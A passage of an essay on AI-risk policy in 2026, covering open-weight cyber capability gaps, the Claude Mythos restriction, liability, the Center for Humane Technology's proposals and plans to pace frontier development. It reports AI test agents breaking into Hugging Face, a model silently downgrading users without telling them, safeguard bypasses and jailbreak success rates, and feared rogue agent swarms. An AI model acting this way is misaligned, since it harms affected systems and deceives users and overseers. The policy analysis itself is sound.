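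Barrett (2026) complained in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that chief executives talk about the danger as though they were passive witnesses to something inevitable that somebody else should prevent. Harris makes a similar point about inevitability, but Barrett concludes that the apocalyptic talk is misdirection. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the executives' motives are a reason to check their evidence rather than to dismiss it.

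The software engineer Ian Duncan fears both of Harris's dangers but rejects a third, loss of control. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) puts extinction by AI in the same class as a planet-killing asteroid and says that estimates of its probability are not based on data. He worries more about cheap hacking. Much of the equipment that runs power grids and water systems uses communication standards from 1979 and the early 1990s, which have no encryption and often no real way to verify who is sending commands. He also suspects that a handful of companies will use the fear of AI to shut everyone else out.

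A little evidence supports that suspicion. According to Lawfare, a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is one anonymous source, but the commercial motive is clear, since free models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones.

### Claude Mythos and the half-year lead

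These arguments applied to a real case in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that look after critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker one.

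How long such a restriction could help depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of an expert's time, to take over. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results show how the models compare but not how they would do against a well-guarded company.

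In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October the research group Epoch AI published a comparison of models on its own index of cybersecurity skill. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warned that some of them rest on only a few tests.

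| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |

Epoch counted back from October, but the lag between the releases themselves was about five months, which agrees with AISI's estimate. More than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open model had matched it on the index, although Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 similar enough to say that such models had "now arrived".

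If open models trail restricted ones by six months, a developer that shares a dangerous model only with defenders in April can expect an equally capable open model in October. If the defenders find a flaw in May and repair it on everyone's computers by July, attackers get the open model too late to exploit it. But if the flaw is in a water system that nobody can replace until the following April, it stays exposed to them for six months. Restricting the original model for another two years would not help, because attackers would use the open one. Restriction therefore gives defenders about six months but does not contain the ability permanently.

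Closed models stay ahead as long as they keep improving. By October the best of them scored 171, so defenders who could use them still had better tools than anyone relying on GLM-5.3. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the repairs and before users had received them. Defenders therefore benefit from the half-year lead only once users install the repairs, and publishing a repair can briefly increase the risk to users.

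The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but objects that Washington was wasting the time it provided. Organisations already struggled to repair flaws as fast as people reported them, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Uren (2026) thought progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That goes too far if six months is enough to repair the most important systems.

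Z.ai defends openness by arguing that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need good defensive tools as much as large companies do. The reporters Baptista and Chen summarised this argument as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit, but in their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

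So far the open release has not produced chaos in Harris's sense, which is disorder nobody can contain. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which people named Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly overhaul of how the industry handles software. The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of chaos because it also rises when defenders find and report them.

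Control tightened well before Black October. Until Mythos, the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone. On 2 June it ordered federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, after Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, the administration banned foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models because it could not easily comply. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that officials were still debating in late June how to release them, though by October Epoch was testing a successor, Claude Fable 5.1. Raskin had predicted that chaos would push society toward dystopia. In this case, the prospect of chaos alone led to much tighter control, though still far short of dystopia.

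The episode also gave critics of concentration specific examples. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. Fable 5 also switched users to the weaker model without telling them when it detected signs that they were using its answers to train a rival model. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch, but only because researchers had objected.

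In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI keeps its most capable models closed, which in Harris's diagram is supposed to prevent this kind of disorder. Hammond had expected basic access controls to deal with most rogue AI, but they failed at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Banning open-weight models would not have prevented the break-in, and a policy of leaving AI to a few trusted companies would almost certainly have included OpenAI.

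## Proposals for following the path, 2025 to 2026

Near the end of the TED talk, Harris listed four measures that he thought people could start on at once. To prevent chaos, he proposed restricting manipulative AI companions for children and adopting product liability standards that would make open-source developers more responsible. To prevent dystopia, he proposed campaigning against pervasive surveillance and protecting AI company employees who report dangers. In its edited text, the Center for Humane Technology calls the measures against chaos "simple, uncontroversial steps".

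Companies that offer AI companions have a reason to keep people talking, because the conversations help them improve their models. Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, calls this a "race to intimacy" in the center's spring 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. The chatbots speak in the first person, are always available and agree with the user even when that does harm. If no company were allowed to offer such a product to children, a company that held back would not lose young users to competitors.

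California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to remind children every three hours to take a break and to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. People injured by a violation can sue. But the law still allows companies to build companions that children become attached to.

This measure fits poorly under chaos. CHT often cites the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had become close to chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI. Both companies ran their chatbots on their own servers and could have changed them at any time. The harm came from the companies' design choices, which giving fewer people access to powerful AI would not have addressed.

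On surveillance, Harris proposed only "global advocacy" rather than a binding rule. A ban would reduce companies' incentive to make surveillance tools because they would have fewer lawful buyers. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden companies to build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and it limits live face recognition by police in public places. But it exempts national security, so it does little to restrain the intelligence agencies that could do most to create Harris's dystopia.

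Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to speak up, and so riskier for a company to take shortcuts in secret. Senator Chuck Grassley's bipartisan AI whistleblower bill would apply nationwide, but it had not become law when CHT's policy team discussed it in the spring. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer in another department who notices something alarming may not be covered.

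### Who would pay for the harm

Product liability is the most developed of the four proposals. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) argues that AI is a product rather than a service, and that the company that makes it is responsible for its design. In its *AI Legislative Guide*, CHT asks lawmakers to define AI as a product in law and to give developers a duty of care toward their customers and "the public at large". The duty to the public matters because the victim of an AI-assisted fraud has usually never been a customer of the company that made the model.

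AI companies have resisted this in court. When Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, the company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Carlton thinks this argument could lead toward legal personhood for AI, and would leave victims trying to sue a chatbot that has no money. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead and treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI as a product, but it too was still a proposal in the spring.

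Under ordinary American product law, someone suing over a bad design generally has to show that the design caused the harm, that the maker could have foreseen the risk, and that a reasonable alternative would have reduced it. A family might argue that a chatbot should have ended a conversation about suicide and directed their child to a crisis line. They could probably show that this design was feasible, but it would be harder to prove that it would have saved the child.

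The harder these things are to prove, the less liability changes the company's incentives. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and would prevent $30 million of harm. Without liability, the company gains nothing by installing it. If every victim could win full damages, installing it would save the company $20 million. But if victims recover only a quarter of the damages, the company can expect to pay $7.5 million without the safeguard, which is less than the safeguard costs.

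Liability also stops working as a deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A firm worth $100 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the other $900 billion of damage. Liability is therefore a reasonable way to deter fraud and unsafe chatbots, but a poor way to prevent an engineered pandemic.

Liability is even harder to apply to open-weight models. Courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone else substantially altered its product, unless the manufacturer should have foreseen the change. Developers of open-weight models know that people will remove the safeguards, so a court might hold them responsible for much of the resulting harm. The court would then have to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative design. It might be a model trained without dangerous material, which developers could still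 publish. But if the alternative were to keep the weights private, liability would amount to a ban on open-weight models, which is the "lock it down" policy that Harris wants to avoid.

Victims may not know which model harmed them. A company that hosts its own model can keep records of what users asked, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home can delete them. Victims may also be unable to collect damages from a volunteer developer with no money or a Chinese company with no American assets. The rule would fall most heavily on wealthy American companies that publish weights, which are not obviously the most dangerous developers.

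Pete Furlong, CHT's senior policy analyst, likes liability partly because it requires little detailed regulation. When the podcast's producer asked which change should come first, he chose clear accountability. That is a sensible choice for harms that happen often, because companies and courts can learn something from each case that applies to the next.

### The seven principles

In April 2026 CHT published a much wider programme. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* sets out seven principles:

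1. AI should be built safely and transparently.
2. AI companies owe the public a duty of care.
3. AI design should center human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
5. Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
6. Countries should agree on limits to AI.
7. Power over AI should be balanced in society.

CHT wants to pursue each through social norms, laws and product design. Most of its measures fit under one of Harris's dangers, though CHT does not sort them that way. The table includes measures from the podcast and the legislative guide.

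| Measure | Main danger | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care and product liability | Chaos | Court judgments, but only after harm |
| Control over one's own likeness | Chaos | Whether AI tools refuse to make fakes |
| Limits on surveillance and data collection | Dystopia | Company records, but rarely secret state programmes |
| Tax breaks for firms that keep workers | Dystopia | Payrolls and tax returns |
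| A public say in how companies build AI | Dystopia | Very little until somebody defines it |
| Testing before release and independent audits | Loss of control | Whether the tests took place and what they found |
| No AI in sensitive infrastructure unless people can verify that it is controllable | Loss of control | Test results, if a reliable test exists |
| International limits | Loss of control | Depends on access to laboratories and data centres |

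The measures against dystopia are the hardest to check. An auditor can establish whether a company tested a model, but has no comparable way to tell whether power is "balanced".

CHT also says, alongside its seventh principle, that power over AI keeps getting more concentrated "even as AI technology spreads through open sourcing and other techniques". That is plausible, since millions of people can download a good model while a few companies own the best ones and most of the computing power. But it complicates the diagram from the TED talk, because society can then move along both of Harris's axes at once and get some chaos and some dystopia together. A diagonal course between the axes is therefore not enough to make a narrow path.

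CHT comes closest to explaining how to match power with responsibility in its second principle, that the obligation to prevent harm should grow with a technology's influence on people's lives at scale. A regulator could apply this, for example, by asking little of a chatbot with 200 users and requiring audits of one with 200 million. But the number of users is a poor measure of an unreleased model's power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Duties for such systems would have to depend on what a model can do and begin before release.

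Harris also proposes giving AI agents the equivalent of driver's licences, to help trace responsibility and make unlicensed agents easy to spot. Banks and online shops could refuse to deal with unlicensed agents. The scheme would work better against careless owners than against criminals, who could build agents that break into computers without permission.

### From product rules to red lines

By March 2026, Harris was placing more emphasis on limits that would stop a company from building a model nobody could control. None of the four steps in the TED talk would have done this. In an interview in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he called for "clear red lines" to keep countries from racing toward AI that escapes human control.

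Harris opened the same interview by joking that CHT had closed because it had solved everything. In this imagined solution, American and Chinese researchers share evidence that AI would go rogue, their governments sign an agreement, and people realise that they have to "put limits on decentralizing ai". He mentions no matching limit on the leading AI companies, although in the serious part of the interview he names concentrated power as a risk and asks how anyone could check it.

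Harris also offered a new argument for caution, saying that AI's benefits cannot prevent its dangers. A cure for cancer would not stop a rogue AI, he said, but a rogue AI could destroy the benefits. Some benefits do directly reduce a danger, however, such as AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Harris's argument therefore supports Buterin's case for building defences first, but it doesn't show that every advance makes people less safe.

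In July, employees of the leading laboratories warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers in late July, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later at least 1,171. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Boaz Barak, who has argued that safety does not require concentrated power.

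Harris overstated the letter. According to *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026), he told a television reporter that 1,300 employees had said "we need to slow down frontier development". Some signers did call for a slowdown in personal comments, but the statement they all signed asks only for a way to slow development if necessary, saying that society "may need the option to buy time".

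The letter is also a fair test of Harris's claim that common knowledge leads to coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. After July, each company could see that senior people at its rivals shared its fears. The companies proposed ways they might slow down, but the letter did not lead them to do so.

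### Amodei's plan and the antitrust suit

The most detailed proposal was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. In his plan, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

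The plan has three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where compliance could be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

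Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's speed can benefit the leading company, whatever its motives, by making it harder for others to catch up. A proposal to prevent loss of control can therefore carry a risk of dystopia.

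American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Such a case normally depends on whether the companies made an agreement. Executives can publicly favour the same policy without making a deal, but a private pact to delay new models would look much more like competitors restricting what they sell. Amodei had already acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver.

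The suit also exposes a difficulty for Harris. He sees coordination as a way out of a dangerous race, but to a customer it means powerful companies agreeing to hold back a better product. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because elected officials would make the decision.

In November, Amodei (2026) moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, and the White House had issued an accord recommending similar steps to the industry. The United States and China had also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei still rejected a pause and supported export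 controls against China, so his plan has the same problem of trust as Hammond's.

*When The Chips Are Down*, a November episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, lists reports that New York's AI safety law had taken effect, that Australia would require companies to report AI breaches, and that AI firms had signed a "Paris Call" on safety, which one safety group considered toothless.

On the Big Technology Podcast, Harris later called for a red line before AI automates AI research. This is more specific than his earlier remarks, but automation comes in degrees. If AI did half of a laboratory's work almost instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. A line at 50% would therefore be a very different rule from one just short of full automation. Amodei says the automation of AI research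 has already started.

Outsiders can try to measure how much AI accelerates research. METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed this at Anthropic in October 2026, according to the same episode notes. A red line would require such a measurement at every leading laboratory, along with an agreed limit.

### Are the fears too vague to test?

In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) thinks the whole discussion has gone wrong. He was writing about the leaders of AI companies rather than Harris, and called their fears "vague and unfalsifiable". He thinks these leaders assume that people will be powerless to respond. He argues that bioweapons are difficult to make, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that most large companies and banks keep offline backups. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to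 release.

"Unfalsifiable" is the wrong word for that last example, because events could falsify the warning about GPT-2 if it turned out to be wrong. Amodei's newer warning is also fairly precise. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Evaluators could test parts of that ability on isolated machines. Sharp's point is stronger for Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, since a good outcome would be compatible with any number in that range.

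His criticism applies better to Harris than to Amodei. Harris says that spreading AI's power will probably cause chaos, but he doesn't say by when, or how much fraud or hacking would count as chaos. He can therefore treat any new incident as confirmation, and say that chaos has only been delayed if a year passes quietly. Red lines have to be more precise than his forecasts, because inspectors cannot enforce them without being able to tell when someone has crossed one.

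### Watching the laboratories without watching everyone

Any limit on AI research gives each company and country a reason to cheat, so someone has to check that they comply. Amodei's model is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The precedent is useful but imperfect. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had been slow to grasp the bank's problems and had not forced it to fix those they found. AI evaluators similarly need the power to halt work, or a regulator who will act on their reports.

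Evaluators would also learn the industry's most valuable secrets. If the same few organisations inspected every laboratory, a thief or a government could target them, and a company that chose and paid its own evaluators could replace the strict ones. The Center for Humane Technology proposes independent auditing with common reporting standards, and legal protection for whistleblowers, who would give the public a second source of information if the auditors became too friendly with the companies.

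Monitoring between countries would have to go further, to data centres and perhaps to individual chips. At first this might affect only a few enormous sites. But if the computing power needed for a dangerous project halved every year, a limit that initially covered clusters of 100,000 chips would have to cover clusters of about 3,000 after five years. Inspections would eventually reach universities and ordinary businesses. Bostrom's surveillance state responds to the same problem of a dangerous ability that keeps getting easier to acquire.

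As their main safeguard, the advocates would monitor companies rather than citizens. Evaluators would examine training methods and safety tests without needing to read everyone's conversations. CHT wants laws against mass surveillance alongside its international limits. Amodei says society must have a say in how people use AI. The hotline with China lets the two governments share warnings without admitting inspectors, but neither can use it to verify that the other is obeying a limit.

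These safeguards are most convincing while only a few organisations can build frontier models. A government could strengthen them by setting out in law who may inspect, what they may look at and when their powers expire. Lawmakers would then have to decide again, at expiry, whether the danger still justified the monitoring. However, a rival willing to wait would also know when the limit might end.
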